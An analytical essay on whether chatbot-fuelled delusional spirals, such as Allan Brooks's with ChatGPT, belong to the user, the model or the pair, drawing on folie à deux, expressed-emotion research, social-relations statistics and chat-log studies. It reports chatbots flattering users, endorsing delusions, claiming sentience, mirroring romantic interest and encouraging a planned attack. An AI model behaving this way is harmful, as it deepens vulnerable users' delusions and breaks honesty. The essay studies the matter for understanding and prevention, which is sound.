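The French psychiatrists Lasègue and Falret coined the term "folie à deux" in the 1870s. *Crime and Folie À Deux* (1956) summarises their account, in which a more intelligent and authoritative "active" partner created the delusion and imposed it on a "passive" one. They thought this was more likely if the two had lived for a long time in isolated intimacy, and if the delusion was plausible and played on the passive partner's hopes and fears. The passive partner often gave in only after an exhausting struggle to bring the active partner to his senses. Lasègue and Falret still considered the passive partner "absurdly credulous" rather than psychotic, and expected a full recovery once the two were separated. A writer called Wier had already recommended separation in 1563 for nuns supposedly possessed by demons.

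So in the original folie à deux ("madness of two"), one person was mad and the other believed him. That doesn't mean the madness belonged to their relationship.

Later psychiatrists described pairs who didn't fit this pattern. In 1942 Alexander Gralnick reviewed 103 cases and distinguished four types, which StatPearls, a medical reference work, sets out:

- Imposed psychosis is the form that Lasègue and Falret described. A delusion passes from a psychotic person to a healthy one, who soon gives it up after separation.
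- In communicated psychosis, the healthy person resists for a long time, then adopts the delusion and keeps it even after separation.
- In induced psychosis, someone who is already psychotic takes on new delusions from another psychotic person.
- In simultaneous psychosis, both people become psychotic at the same time, and both have risk factors for it.

Simultaneous psychosis is the only one of the four types without an inducer, so it comes closest to a disorder that can be attributed to the pair. But even this type may be two individual illnesses with a common cause, especially in siblings, who can share a genetic risk.

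Anyone who compares a chatbot case to folie à deux therefore needs to specify the type. Keith Sakata, a San Francisco psychiatrist, makes the comparison in Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse*. He had treated a dozen inpatients whose psychotic episodes had worsened through obsessive chatbot use. He describes folie à deux as two people "with early delusions" who reinforce each other, which is closer to the induced or simultaneous type than to the original type. That description fits his patients, many of whom had a mental illness, used drugs or had another risk factor before they used chatbots.

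The diagnosis of shared delusion fits Brooks less well. The imposed type requires one party to have had the delusion first, and neither did. Brooks started with an idle thought about pi, and ChatGPT had no theory of chronoarithmics to pass on. His fifty-odd requests for reassurance do resemble the long resistance in communicated psychosis. The simultaneous type fits the timing best, since Brooks and ChatGPT developed the theory together, but psychiatrists devised that type for two people who were each at risk of psychosis.

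It can be just as hard to identify the inducer when both parties are human. *Folie a Deux* (Bhutani and Huremovic, 2021) describes a 47-year-old woman in hospital with gastroenteritis. On the day she was due to go home, she hid under her bed and demanded that staff call the FBI. Her mother, who was wearing a hospital gown and whom the psychiatrists took for another patient, told them that it was all true and the room was bugged. The two women had lived alone together since the father's death 27 years earlier. The mother seemed more frightened, while the daughter decided what they would disclose. The daughter had recently told her mother more about the supposed crime against her, which suggests that the delusion began with the daughter, but a recipient can also elaborate on a delusion. The psychiatrists never established which woman was the inducer. They formally evaluated only the daughter,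 because only she was their patient.

A complete chat log would at least show who said what first. In a chatbot case the clinician also has only one patient, and so runs the same risk of examining one side thoroughly and the other hardly at all.

### What separation can show

If a belief fades after two people separate, their relationship was probably sustaining it. In a shared delusion, the "secondary", who acquired the delusion, typically loses it when away from the "primary", the person with the original psychosis. Keshavan (2025), in *Other Schizophrenia Spectrum and Psychotic Disorders*, still gives this as the reason to identify the primary.

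Later reviews cast some doubt on this. In *The nosological significance of Folie à Deux*, Arnone, Patel and Tan (2006) compared 42 cases published from 1993 to 2005 with 61 cases from an earlier review covering 1942 to 1993. In the newer cases, 12 of the 42 secondaries (29%) had an additional diagnosis, such as schizophrenia or depression, compared with 89% in the older cases. Only 8 of the 42 were treated by separation alone, and most received medication. Arnone and colleagues concluded that separation is not always enough, and that the primary may only trigger an illness in someone who would have become ill anyway.

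The finding that many secondaries were ill themselves is important, but the rest of the argument is weaker. The treatment figures show what doctors chose to do, and when a doctor prescribes an antipsychotic on the first day, no one can tell whether separation alone would have worked. Arnone and colleagues also stress that primaries and secondaries had similar psychiatric histories, but they infer this from a difference that was not statistically significant. Only 10 primaries and 5 secondaries had such a history, and with so few cases a real twofold difference could easily fail to reach significance. Their earlier study is better evidence about separation, because it found that symptoms sometimes persisted afterward. StatPearls adds that separation may even make the condition worse.

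The claim that separation works is also somewhat circular. StatPearls advises clinicians to consider another diagnosis if the delusions persist after the partners separate. Clinicians who follow this advice will exclude many of the cases in which separation failed, so separation will look more effective than it is. The same could happen with chatbots. If investigators attribute a delusion to the pair only when it ended with the conversation, they can't cite those recoveries as evidence that such delusions end with the conversation.

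If a belief persists after the user and chatbot are separated, that also proves little. A user may keep a belief for years after deleting the app, even if he would never have formed it without the chatbot.

### The manuals' answer

The diagnostic manuals no longer treat folie à deux as a separate disorder. According to StatPearls, it was called "shared paranoid disorder" in DSM-III and "shared psychotic disorder" in DSM-IV. DSM-5 removed it as a separate disorder and kept it as an example in a residual category of psychotic disorders. ICD-10 had a diagnosis of "induced delusional disorder", which ICD-11 includes under delusional disorder (CISMeF, *Delusional disorder*).

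Under each of these labels, the patient is an individual rather than the pair. DSM-5, which Bhutani and Huremovic quote, refers to "delusional symptoms in the partner of an individual with delusional disorder". It adds that the dominant person's delusion provides the content for the partner's, and that the partner might not otherwise fully meet the criteria for a delusional disorder. The partner's diagnosis still includes a claim about where the delusion came from.

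Folie à deux is therefore a good precedent for saying that a user has a delusion and that a chatbot supplied much of its content, but a weak one for saying that the delusion belongs to both. Even the more modest claim rests on thin evidence, because the condition is hard to study in a controlled way. *Folie à Deux and the Courts* (2010) notes that, more than a century after psychiatrists first described the condition, most of what they know about it comes from case reports and anecdotes.

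### Relatives and relapse

Research on expressed emotion grew out of work that George Brown and his colleagues in London began in 1956 on what happened to people with schizophrenia after they left hospital. They wanted to know whether patients who went to live with a spouse or parents were more likely to stay well. According to *Measuring emotions*, a history of this research, those patients relapsed more often than the ones who went to independent accommodation. The researchers then tried to identify what about some families led to relapse.

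The standard way to rate expressed emotion is the Camberwell Family Interview. A close relative talks about the patient, and trained assessors measure how much criticism, hostility and emotional over-involvement the relative expresses. The interview takes a long time. *Study on psychoeducation enhancing results of adherence in patients with schizophrenia (SPERA-S)*, a trial protocol, instead uses a short questionnaire for the relative to fill in. A score of at least 24 for criticism or 28 for over-involvement counts as high.

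Both methods score only what the relative says, so they measure one person's attitude to another, although the result is treated as a measure of the family. The score does seem to reflect how the two get on. *Effectiveness of family psychoeducation for major depressive disorder* describes a study that also observed couples together. Spouses with high ratings criticised and disagreed with their depressed partners more often, and the partners disclosed less about themselves.

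By the 1990s, some prominent studies had failed to find the link between expressed emotion and relapse. Butzlaff and Hooley (1998), in *Expressed Emotion and Psychiatric Relapse*, therefore combined all 27 available studies of schizophrenia. Expressed emotion was a significant and robust predictor of relapse, most strongly in patients whose illness was more chronic. The average effect was larger in mood disorders and eating disorders, so the link is not limited to schizophrenia.

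Later work has supported the result. *Caregiving processes and expressed emotion in psychosis, a cross-cultural, meta-analytic review* (Sener, Angmark and Shaikh, 2019) pooled 34 studies of 1,982 people and found relapse 95% more likely with high expressed emotion than with low. *Integrity of literature on expressed emotion and relapse in schizophrenia* (Weintraub, Hall and colleagues, 2017) looked for statistical signs of selective publication and concluded that the literature was sound. Some individual studies report much larger effects. In one study of 39 people with depression, 59% of those living with spouses high in expressed emotion relapsed and none of the others did. A bipolar study in *Association Between Expressed Emotion and Relapse of Bipolar Disorder* found relapse rates of 100% with high expressed emotion and 0% with low. Small samples produce extremes like these, and another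 study of depression found no clear link, so a near doubling of risk is more believable.

Expressed emotion may predict relapse without causing it, since the sickest patients may both give their relatives the most to criticise and relapse the most. The best evidence against this objection comes from treatment studies. *The Effect of Family Interventions on Relapse and Rehospitalization in Schizophrenia* analysed 25 studies of programmes that helped relatives understand and cope with the illness, and found that including relatives could reduce the relapse rate by 20 percent. This makes it likely that families do affect relapse, though the programmes might also work in other ways, such as by getting patients to take their medication. Hooley and Gotlib (2000), in *A diathesis-stress conceptualization of expressed emotion and clinical outcome*, accepted that the treatments worked but said that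 little was known about how expressed emotion develops.

Through all of this, clinicians have continued to diagnose the patient alone. High expressed emotion affects the course of the patient's illness, and a clinician can act on it without deciding that the family has an illness.

Researchers could study chatbots in the same way, by rating how a chatbot talks to each user before any harm occurs and then following all users. Sakata's patients don't include anyone who stayed well, and neither do the 17 reported cases of AI-fuelled delusional thinking that the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and his colleagues examined, which Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* describes.

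However, researchers would need a different rating scale for chatbots. A sycophantic chatbot would score close to zero for criticism and hostility, so it might look like an ideal relative. Only over-involvement has an obvious counterpart in the chatbot cases, where the problem is usually too little disagreement.

### When the partner is a chatbot

People had delusions about technology long before chatbots, often that radios were listening to them or satellites were spying on them. Nobody attributes these delusions to the pair of person and device, because a radio broadcasts the same programme whatever the listener believes. A chatbot's replies depend on what the user has written, which makes it much more like a spouse than a radio in this respect.

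Several features of folie à deux also appear in the chatbot cases. ChatGPT's praise appealed to Brooks's hopes, since he already felt he was meant for something greater. Bhutani and Huremovic note that people with a shared delusion usually go on functioning, and Morrin's team similarly found clear delusions in chatbot users without hallucinations or disordered thought. Social isolation is also common to both, though less clearly in Brooks's case, because he was sending screenshots to four friends. Brooks's episode was much faster, taking about three weeks of very heavy use, whereas the average exposure to the primary was about six years in the newer cases that Arnone and colleagues reviewed.

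A chatbot differs from the second person in a shared delusion because it may express a belief without having one. Dohnány and colleagues say that they use a chatbot's "belief" or "delusion" to mean only its capacity to play the role of someone who has it. It's also safer to speak of endorsement, meaning a message labelled as expressing apparent belief in a delusional idea, because the term describes the text and not an inner state. *Folie à Deux and the Courts* mentions a reported case in which the second party was a dog. Its elderly owner's delusions had conditioned its behaviour, and she could easily have taken that behaviour as confirmation, whether or not the dog believed anything. This difference weakens pair attribution if the claim is that user and chatbot share a delusion, because only the user can be deluded, but the feedback loop between them doesn't require a second mind.

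A chatbot also has no life outside the conversation. A human inducer takes the delusion to work and into later relationships, and a psychiatrist can find it by interviewing her alone. Apart from saved notes, ChatGPT's endorsement of chronoarithmics existed only in its conversations with Brooks. This strengthens the case for attributing the failure to the pair, because the endorsement can't be described as a standing condition of the model, although its general tendency to flatter can. The lack of an outside life also removes some of the usual checks on a delusion. A spouse would eventually want to sleep or talk about something else, but a chatbot, as Dohnány and colleagues point out, makes no demands of its own and poses no risk of rejection.

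Millions of people use the same model, which mostly weakens the case for attributing failures to the pair. If one man had encouraged delusions in hundreds of acquaintances, few people would describe hundreds of faulty relationships. They would attribute the problem to him, as they do to the leader when a whole cult adopts his beliefs. But a cult leader spreads a single doctrine, whereas Brooks came away with a theory of numbers and Torres with a mission to wake souls from a false reality. The tendency to encourage delusions belongs to the model, but their content depends much more on the user. This division is only approximate, because Morrin's team found the same few themes across their cases: a revelation about reality, a sentient or divine AI, and a romantic attachment. The large number of users doesn't settle how to divide responsibility either. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users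 when Dohnány and colleagues wrote, and a support group knew of only a few hundred cases, but nobody knows how many cases went unreported or how many users ever raised a comparable idea.

A chatbot's maker can change it for every user with a single update. Therapists can teach relatives to be less critical, but only one family at a time, and nobody designed the relatives. Dohnány and colleagues describe the balance between encouraging companionship and maintaining boundaries as partly a design choice, which companies make under commercial pressure to keep people using the product. This weakens pair attribution as a complete account of a case, because the pair doesn't include the company that determined much of how the chatbot would behave. A description of a married couple rarely leaves out anyone with that much influence over how one spouse behaves.

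The user can't treat the chatbot, but he can open a new conversation or instruct it to argue with him, and Dohnány and colleagues note that chatbots tend to give way too readily when challenged. Someone living with a domineering and deluded relative has no such option. This slightly strengthens the case for attributing failures to the pair, because the user can partly set the terms of the exchange. But it is a poor reason to blame him, since a deluded person seldom wants to reset the source of the delusion. Nor does a chatbot's giving way amount to recovery, as Torres based his next belief on ChatGPT's confession to him.

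In folie à deux, a psychiatrist can give an antipsychotic to the primary, the person the delusion came from, who may then recover. Starting a new conversation clears a chatbot's messages but doesn't change its training, so a lasting repair has to come from its maker. This again weakens the case for treating user and chatbot as a self-contained pair. A human partner, however, can refuse to be examined. *Folie à Deux and the Courts* recounts State v. La Plant, a murder case in which the defendant claimed folie à deux and asked for a joint psychological evaluation with his common-law wife. She refused, and the appeals court ruled that it had no authority to compel her. A chatbot can't refuse, but the company that runs it may decline to provide the version the user was talking to.

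## Tests for deciding whether a failure belongs to the pair

The triviality objection to pair attribution is that if a failure belongs to the pair whenever both sides were necessary, then every failure in every conversation does, and the attribution is uninformative. ChatGPT would never have praised Allan Brooks's mathematics if he had typed nothing, just as a chatbot wouldn't have given a cook a good recipe if the cook hadn't asked for one.

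*Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions* (Gulay, Picco and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that relationships between people and AI systems are "co-created", neither wholly directed by the person nor determined by the AI. That was reasonable for a study that watched 22 researchers work with chatbots and compared how they described the chatbot with how they dealt with it. But it doesn't help decide whether a particular failure belongs to the pair, because harmless relationships are co-created too. Dohnány and colleagues make the stronger claim that neither side would produce these risks alone, but this can be false in a particular case, since some people would have formed much the same delusion from radio broadcasts.

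To answer the objection, an investigator needs tests that some harmful conversations pass and others fail. Four are worth applying, listed here from easiest to hardest to carry out: reciprocity, substitution, an interaction effect and prediction.

### Reciprocity and substitution

A conversation passes the reciprocity test if each party's messages change the other's. Some harmful conversations fail it. For example, a man may arrive with a finished theory and type it out for days regardless of the replies, or a chatbot may give the same dangerous medical advice to anyone who mentions a symptom. Conversations with Chandra and colleagues' chatbot, which made things up at random, also fail because its messages didn't depend on the user's. Dohnány and colleagues, however, found influence running both ways in simulated conversations about paranoia. A good tutorial also passes, so the test can rule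 out a failure of the pair but does little to establish one.

In research on pairs of people, Kenny (2021) distinguishes generalized reciprocity, where John likes people in general and people in general like him, from dyadic reciprocity, where John and James especially like each other. Both are correlations between people's feelings, not message-by-message influence, but the distinction also applies to chatbots. If a chatbot is effusive with everyone and everyone warms to it, the pattern belongs to the chatbot. Reciprocity is evidence for attributing a failure to the pair only when the chatbot is unusually effusive with this user and he is unusually open with it.

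In the substitution test, an investigator replaces either the user or the chatbot, keeps the other, and checks whether the harmful pattern continues. If it continues with other chatbots, that points to the user, and if it continues with other users, that points to the model. If it continues in both cases, either party was enough to produce it. The pair is a serious candidate only if replacing either one stops the pattern.

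The replacements should be typical, meaning other chatbots that this person might well have used and other people who might well have raised the subject. Some chatbot would nearly always have been cautious enough to avoid the harm, and some user sceptical enough. If finding one of each were sufficient, almost every case would pass the test and the triviality objection would apply again.

Replacing a party also has limits as a test. In *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, Fresh and Shin (2026) imagine an experiment in which a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll each talk to a chatbot instructed to be rude. The therapist calms it down and has a fairly civil conversation. The troll insults it at once, and the exchange gets steadily nastier. The experimenter assigned them the same chatbot, but their conversations differed because of what the two people were like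 beforehand.

In Fresh and Shin's terms, an experimenter assigns a policy, the rules that determine what a chatbot writes next given the conversation so far. If a spiral disappears when a different chatbot takes over, the investigator learns that changing the policy mattered, but not which messages caused the harm. He also can't simply hold the user's messages fixed, because Brooks's later messages were replies to ChatGPT, and many would make no sense as replies to something else. Fresh and Shin warn that some comparisons of this sort are ill-posed, so no amount of data will settle them.

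### The social relations model

Replacing each party once shows only whether a pattern of failure belongs to the pair. To measure how much of it does, researchers have to test every combination of several models and several users. Psychologists who study pairs have a standard method for this, the social relations model, which Kenny and Larry La Voie developed in the late 1970s.

Locke (2016), in *Social Relations Model*, explains it with a team of four, one of whom trusts another a great deal. It may be a team in which everyone trusts everyone. The person doing the trusting may be trusting by nature, or the other may be someone whom people generally trust. Or this person may trust that one in particular, more than either of their general tendencies would lead us to expect. For chatbots, the same division gives:

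outcome = overall mean + model effect + user effect + interaction + error

The overall mean is the average result across all models and users. The model effect is how far one model's average, taken over all users, lies above or below that mean. The user effect is the same measure for one user, or one kind of user, taken over all models. The interaction effect is what remains of a pair's result after subtracting the overall mean, the model effect and the user effect. Error is the chance variation between conversations of the same pair.

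The method has some strict requirements:

- There must be at least two members on each side. Kenny (1998), in *Social Relations Modeling Information*, calls a study in which everyone in one group meets everyone in another a block design, and gives the example of four men who each talk to the same four women. Models and users fit this design well. Married couples don't, because each person belongs to only one pair.
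- Each pair must talk more than once. Otherwise, as Kenny, in *Mathematics of the SRM*, explains, nobody can separate the interaction from error.
- The outcome should be a measurement with even steps, such as a seven-point rating, rather than a yes or no. Researchers can meet this condition by using the rate of harm in each pairing, but they then have to choose a scale for the rates.
- The researchers must say whose behaviour they are measuring. One person may trust another more than he is trusted in return, and likewise a chatbot's endorsement of an idea and the user's belief in it are two different outcomes.

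Testing only a few users also tends to inflate the apparent differences between models. A model's average over three users depends partly on how well it suited those three, so the estimated model effect includes some of the interaction between model and user. In Kenny's example with six people, the variance between their average ways of behaving falls from 1.772 to 1.306 after he corrects for this inflation. A small study can therefore attribute a failure to the model when it came from a poor fit between the model and those users.

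### Two invented examples

The rates in this table are invented. They give the share of users whose conversations escalate into a delusional spiral.

| Invented example: tripling | Low-risk users | High-risk users |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 3% |
| Model B | 3% | 9% |

The overall mean is 4%. Model A averages 2% and model B 6%, so the model effects are −2 and +2 percentage points. Low-risk users average 2% and high-risk users 6%, so the user effects are also −2 and +2 points. With no interaction, high-risk users of B would escalate at a rate of 4 + 2 + 2 = 8%. The actual rate is 9%, so the interaction is 1 point. The other three cells also differ from their no-interaction rates by 1 point each.

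An interaction is usually expressed as a difference between differences. Being high-risk adds 6 points with B and 2 points with A, so the interaction is 4 points, which is as large as the 4% average. Its share of the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is much smaller. The variance is 9, of which the model contributes 4, the user 4 and the interaction 1, or about 11%.

The interaction almost disappears on another common scale, the logarithm of the odds, which analysts usually use for yes-or-no outcomes. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Being high-risk raises the log-odds by 1.12 with A and by 1.16 with B, a difference of 0.04. That means it roughly triples the odds with either model.

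B is worse than A for everyone, so the failure belongs to the model. Substitution alone would have misleadingly suggested a failure of the pair, because replacing either the model or the user lowers the risk equally. Switching a high-risk user from B to A cuts the risk from 9% to 3%, and so does replacing him with a low-risk user of B. The arithmetic is symmetrical, and high-risk users do worse with both models, but being vulnerable isn't a failure, and A's results show that a model can serve the same people with a third of the harm.

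The next table is also invented, and its models have nothing to do with the previous two.

| Invented example: crossover | Low-risk users | High-risk users |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 9% |
| Model B | 9% | 1% |

Both models average 5%, and so do both kinds of user. The model and user effects are therefore zero, and all the variance comes from the interaction between model and user. Changing the scale can't remove this interaction, because A is safer for low-risk users and B is safer for high-risk users on any scale that preserves the order of the rates. Which model is worse depends on the user. On these figures, a spiral between A and a high-risk user is a failure of the pair.

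Real results seem closer to the tripling example. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) paired each of nine chatbots with each of 30 simulated users. Each simulated user was a language model prompted to play a person with one of five vulnerabilities, such as psychosis or insecure attachment, and one of six aims, such as getting a belief validated. Each pair talked three times, for 810 conversations in total, and another model rated from 1 to 10 how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was.

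Both the chatbot and the kind of user made a large difference. The interactions between them were statistically clear but much smaller. The published test statistics imply that, of the variance due to these effects, about 42% came from the chatbot, 46% from the user's vulnerability and aim, and 12% from differences in how chatbots responded to a vulnerability or to an aim. These figures leave out the three-way interaction between vulnerability, aim and chatbot. Including it would probably raise the 12% somewhat.

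Even that 12% needs careful interpretation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02 on a scale that starts at 1, so its scores could barely vary between users. A model at the bottom of the scale will produce a statistical interaction with any model that isn't, whether or not it suits some users better than others. The ratings also measure the chatbot's conduct, not harm to a person. Still, Grok 4 behaved badly with a broad range of users, which suggests the problem lies in the model, while the behaviour of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro depended more on who was talking to them.

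### Prediction

To apply the prediction test, researchers first forecast harm from separate facts about each party, such as the user's psychiatric history, sleep, drug use and isolation, and how often the model generally flatters people or endorses false claims. They then add a description of the exchange, such as how much bolder the user's claims become after an endorsement and how readily the model endorses them again. If this improves the forecasts for new cases, the description contains predictive information that the separate facts don't.

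The description must come from early in the conversation, because by the last week of a spiral the log already contains the harm that the description is supposed to predict. The test also requires many cases with known outcomes, including plenty that ended well, so one investigator with one log can't run it.

Prediction and the interaction effect can give different answers. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, facts about the two parties are the same in the runs that ended in delusion and those that ended in the truth, so they can't distinguish the runs, but the first few exchanges might. Under the social relations model, this difference between runs would count as error because it doesn't recur when the same pair talks again. A small interaction effect therefore shows that two parties were not especially badly matched, but not that a particular conversation between them went wrong because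 of something either would usually do.

### Fragile glass

Suppose a model amplifies users' beliefs only when the users are vulnerable. A critic can still say that this trait belongs to the model alone. A glass is fragile even when nothing is striking it, and the model has a disposition to amplify vulnerable people's beliefs even when no vulnerable person is using it.

This objection applies even to the crossover example. Locke describes a person's average way of treating others as a "consistent disposition", and the social relations model includes only such averages in the model effect. But a disposition needn't be an average. The crossover table can also be read as showing that model A tends to escalate with high-risk users and model B with low-risk ones, and both tendencies are facts about the models. When Weilnhammer and colleagues ran the same conversations with psychologically healthy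 simulated users, the chatbots behaved significantly better, and the researchers concluded that the risks were specific to vulnerable users "rather than a general property of AI chatbot behavior". The critic would reply that a chatbot can be disposed to behave badly with vulnerable users even while it is talking to healthy ones, just as a glass is fragile even when nothing is striking it.

A defender of pair attribution might point out that the failure can equally be rewritten as a fact about the users, since high-risk users tend to escalate with A. But that gives two dispositions, one belonging to A and one to the users, and still nothing to attribute to the pair itself.

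A more persuasive argument is that some patterns can't be described without naming both sides. "Flatters people who say they have made a discovery" describes ChatGPT, and the user could be anyone who makes that claim. But over Brooks's three weeks with ChatGPT, each side kept building on the other's last message, so ChatGPT's half of the log can't be understood without his.

This reply shows that the pattern belongs to the pair, as a game belongs to both players, but not that the pair can cause harm beyond what the two parties bring to it. A policy, in Fresh and Shin's sense, already covers what a chatbot would write after any possible history, including Brooks's. That policy, Brooks's own habits of reply and some luck are enough to produce the conversation.

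For someone judging a case, I would not let the metaphysics decide it.

A more important test is whether anyone can say in advance which users are in danger. If a tester can describe them ("people who have barely slept for a week and believe they have made a discovery"), and the model fails more often with new users who fit the description, the critic is right and the fault is the model's, however few such users there are. If the only accurate description of who is in danger is the log itself, calling the failure a disposition of the model adds nothing, and the failure is better attributed to the pair. By this test, the failure in the crossover example belongs to the pair only until someone works out which users A endangers, after which it is a known weakness of A. Whether the weakness also counts as a malfunction depends on what the model is for, the same question that arose in applying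 harmful dysfunction to marriages.

### A manual of machine disorders

Watson and Hessami (2025), in *Psychopathia Machinalis*, take the critic's side throughout. They describe 32 dysfunctions of AI systems, from making up facts to discarding human values altogether, and group them under seven headings in the style of a psychiatric manual. They use psychiatry as an analogy and don't suggest that machines suffer from mental illness. They define a dysfunction as a persistent deviation from the system's normal or intended operation, and include only those with a plausible cause specific to AI.

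Attributing the failure to the model works well for many of Watson and Hessami's entries. "Parasitic Hyperempathy", in which an AI puts a user's comfort ahead of accuracy, is close to sycophancy, and a developer can test a model for it with almost any user. "Symbiotic Delusion Syndrome" is a worse fit. Watson and Hessami define it as a delusion that an AI and a user construct and reinforce together, but they classify it as the AI's failure to resist harmful ideas. Under training factors, they list a bias towards agreeing with users and a "delusion-prone user". A user's proneness to delusion isn't part of the model's training, and it isn't specific to AI.

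They also ran a small trial of the categories. Twelve volunteers read 20 short case descriptions and chose one of three dysfunctions for each. On average they picked the most popular answer 83.8% of the time, and two self-described experts agreed with a kappa of 0.70. In one case, a chatbot flattered a man named Chail and encouraged him in a planned attack. The volunteers could choose a tendency to become terse and uncooperative, a tendency to misreport one's own reasoning, or Symbiotic Delusion Syndrome. They could not answer that the delusion was Chail's own. The trial is some evidence that people can tell the categories apart, but it couldn't have shown that the dysfunctions belong to the machine.

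Engineers may still find such a manual more useful than a theory of pairs, because they can redesign only the machine.

### Common errors

People can easily pick the scale that supports the verdict they want. In the tripling example, a lawyer for B's developer could correctly cite the 4-point interaction and blame the pair, while a lawyer for the user could correctly cite the nearly identical odds ratios and blame the model. Investigators should choose the scale before they see the results, and report the other one too. An interaction that disappears on one scale, as this one does, is weak grounds for blaming the pair. Weilnhammer and colleagues made a check of this kind when they repeated their main analysis with a method that uses only the order of the ratings, not the distances between them, and reached the same broad conclusions.

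Testing only one kind of user is more often an accident. In the crossover example, a tester who tries only high-risk users will find that A is nine times as dangerous as B, and one who tries only low-risk users will find the reverse. Each will report a bad model, and neither can detect the interaction. Cases reported in the press have the same problem, since each involves one user and usually one chatbot. Testing each pairing only once is nearly as bad, because one unlucky conversation then looks like a bad match.

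Investigators also forget to ask what share of a model's users are the kind it harms. The two models in the crossover example have equal escalation rates overall only because the table weights both kinds of user equally. If nine users in ten are low-risk, A leads to escalation in 1.8% of all users and B in 8.2%, and the choice of model accounts for 64% of the variance. On a companionship app where nine users in ten are high-risk, the two rates are reversed. The models are the same in both settings, so a claim that one is safer overall means little unless it specifies who uses them. This is why Weilnhammer and colleagues warn that leaderboards can mislead unless they specify which users a model fails.

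However, the mix of users doesn't change the verdict on one person's case. A high-risk user who was harmed with A had a 9% chance of harm and would have had a 1% chance with B, no matter how many users are like him.

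## Measuring who influences whom in chat logs

Tracing how a particular spiral developed from one message to the next requires the conversations themselves, not just rates of harm across models and users. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used chat logs donated by nineteen people who had been through delusional episodes with a chatbot. It estimated how much one endorsing message raised the likelihood of later ones, both from the same party and from the other. It found influence in both directions, as the theory of bidirectional belief amplification predicts, but the strongest influence was the chatbot's on itself, which is a difficulty for attributing these failures to the pair.

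### The logs and the people who gave them

The logs contain 390,447 messages, 180,921 from users and 209,526 from chatbots. Many participants came from the Human Line Project, the support group that Allan Brooks works for, and others had already told their stories to the press. One participant died by suicide. About half the logs involved a novel pseudoscientific theory, such as a method of faster-than-light travel, and about half involved the idea that the chatbot was sentient.

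People who join a support group or speak to a journalist are unlikely to be typical even of users who become deluded, and the study had no comparison group of users who stayed well. Its results therefore describe how severe spirals proceed, but not how often they happen or why they happened to these people. The messages are also unevenly spread across participants. One participant supplied 31% of them and two together supplied nearly half, while five people gave a single conversation each and supplied less than 1% in total.

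Of the chats where the researchers could identify the model, 81% were with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had to make less fawning in April 2025, and 12% were with GPT-5. The study is therefore almost entirely about one company's chatbots. The data also can't separate the chatbot's effect from the user's in the way the social relations model requires, because the 19 people didn't talk to a range of chatbots.

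### Labelling the messages

The labels come from an inventory of 28 message types that members of the same team built in an earlier study of these logs. Stanford HAI's *AI’s ‘Delusional Spirals’ (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) describes that study, whose first author was the computer scientist Jared Moore.

To label each message, a language model read it along with the three before it and scored from 0 to 10 how well it fitted the description of each type. A message counted as an endorsement if it scored at least 7 for expressing an implausible belief in earnest, rather than in fiction or metaphor. By this measure, users endorsed a delusional idea in 15.3% of their messages and chatbots in 28.6% of theirs. The chatbots' rate was nearly twice the users', though a longer reply also has more room for a sentence that counts as an endorsement.

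To check the labels, the researchers drew 20 messages of each type, half of which the language model had marked as fitting that type, and had people classify them without seeing the model's answers. Across all types, agreement among the people had a kappa of 0.61, and agreement between the model and their majority had a kappa of 0.57. The model did worse on endorsement, at 0.49 for chatbot messages and 0.40 for user messages. By comparison, the two clinicians who judged parents and children together in the trial of relational criteria had a kappa of 0.58.

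Twenty messages are too few to say much about any one label, but the errors were mostly false positives. Among messages drawn at random, the language model gave 49 positive labels across the 28 types, and the human majority rejected 30 of them. The shares of 15.3% and 28.6% may therefore be too high. Random mislabelling would usually make one message a worse predictor of the next and so hide some real influence. But the labeller also saw the preceding messages, which could have the opposite effect. If an obviously delusional message from the user makes the labeller more likely to mark the chatbot's reply as endorsement, the two labels will occur together more often than delusion and endorsement actually do.

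### Affection, sentience and long conversations

In the inventory, chatbots also claimed or implied that they had feelings or consciousness in 21% of their messages, and in all but one of the logs. Fifteen of the 19 users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot at least five times. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience.

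The first figure looks like simple mirroring. The second is more interesting because a user can declare love without mentioning consciousness, and the chatbot introduced that subject. Similarly, Brooks offered an idea about numbers, and the chatbot responded with a plan to warn the security agencies.

Both kinds of message were also associated with long conversations. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages, and after the chatbot claimed sentience it was more than 50% longer. The researchers compared messages at the same relative position in their conversations, such as halfway through. A message halfway through a conversation of 1,000 messages has 500 still to come, and one halfway through a conversation of 20 has ten, regardless of what the messages say. The result therefore means that long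 conversations contain more affection and more claims of sentience, but the method can't establish whether these keep people talking. Perhaps they do, or perhaps people who talk to a chatbot for days become fond of it.

### Four pathways

Mehta and colleagues divided influence into four pathways: chatbot to user, user to chatbot, chatbot to itself, and user to itself. Sycophancy involves the first two. The user influences the chatbot when the chatbot adopts the user's belief, and the chatbot influences the user when its agreement encourages the user to repeat that belief. A party's influence on itself is its tendency to keep endorsing a belief because it has endorsed it before.

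For each message, the statistical model estimates the log-odds that it is an endorsement:

log-odds of endorsement = α + (β × z) for the other party's past + (β × z) for the speaker's own past

α is the speaker's baseline, the log-odds of an endorsement when nobody has endorsed anything recently. Each z is a running total of earlier endorsements, with older ones counting less. Each turn by the influenced party multiplies the total by exp(−λ), so a large λ means that influence fades quickly. The strength β converts the total into a change in log-odds. After k turns, one endorsing message adds β × exp(−λk) to the log-odds. The baselines and strengths can differ between participants, but each pathway has a single λ for everyone.

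In the model, the totals return to zero at the start of a new conversation. This is an assumption, so the study doesn't show that a new conversation clears the influence, and a chatbot with memory may well carry some of it over.

The table gives the fitted averages. The half-life is the number of turns for half of the influence to disappear. The last column is the average amount a pathway added to the log-odds at any moment in the logs.

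| Pathway | Strength (β) | Decay (λ) | Half-life in turns | Average influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on user | 1.27 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| User on chatbot | 2.57 | 1.48 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.24 | 0.27 | 2.54 | 1.08 |
| User on self | 1.01 | 0.29 | 2.40 | 0.39 |

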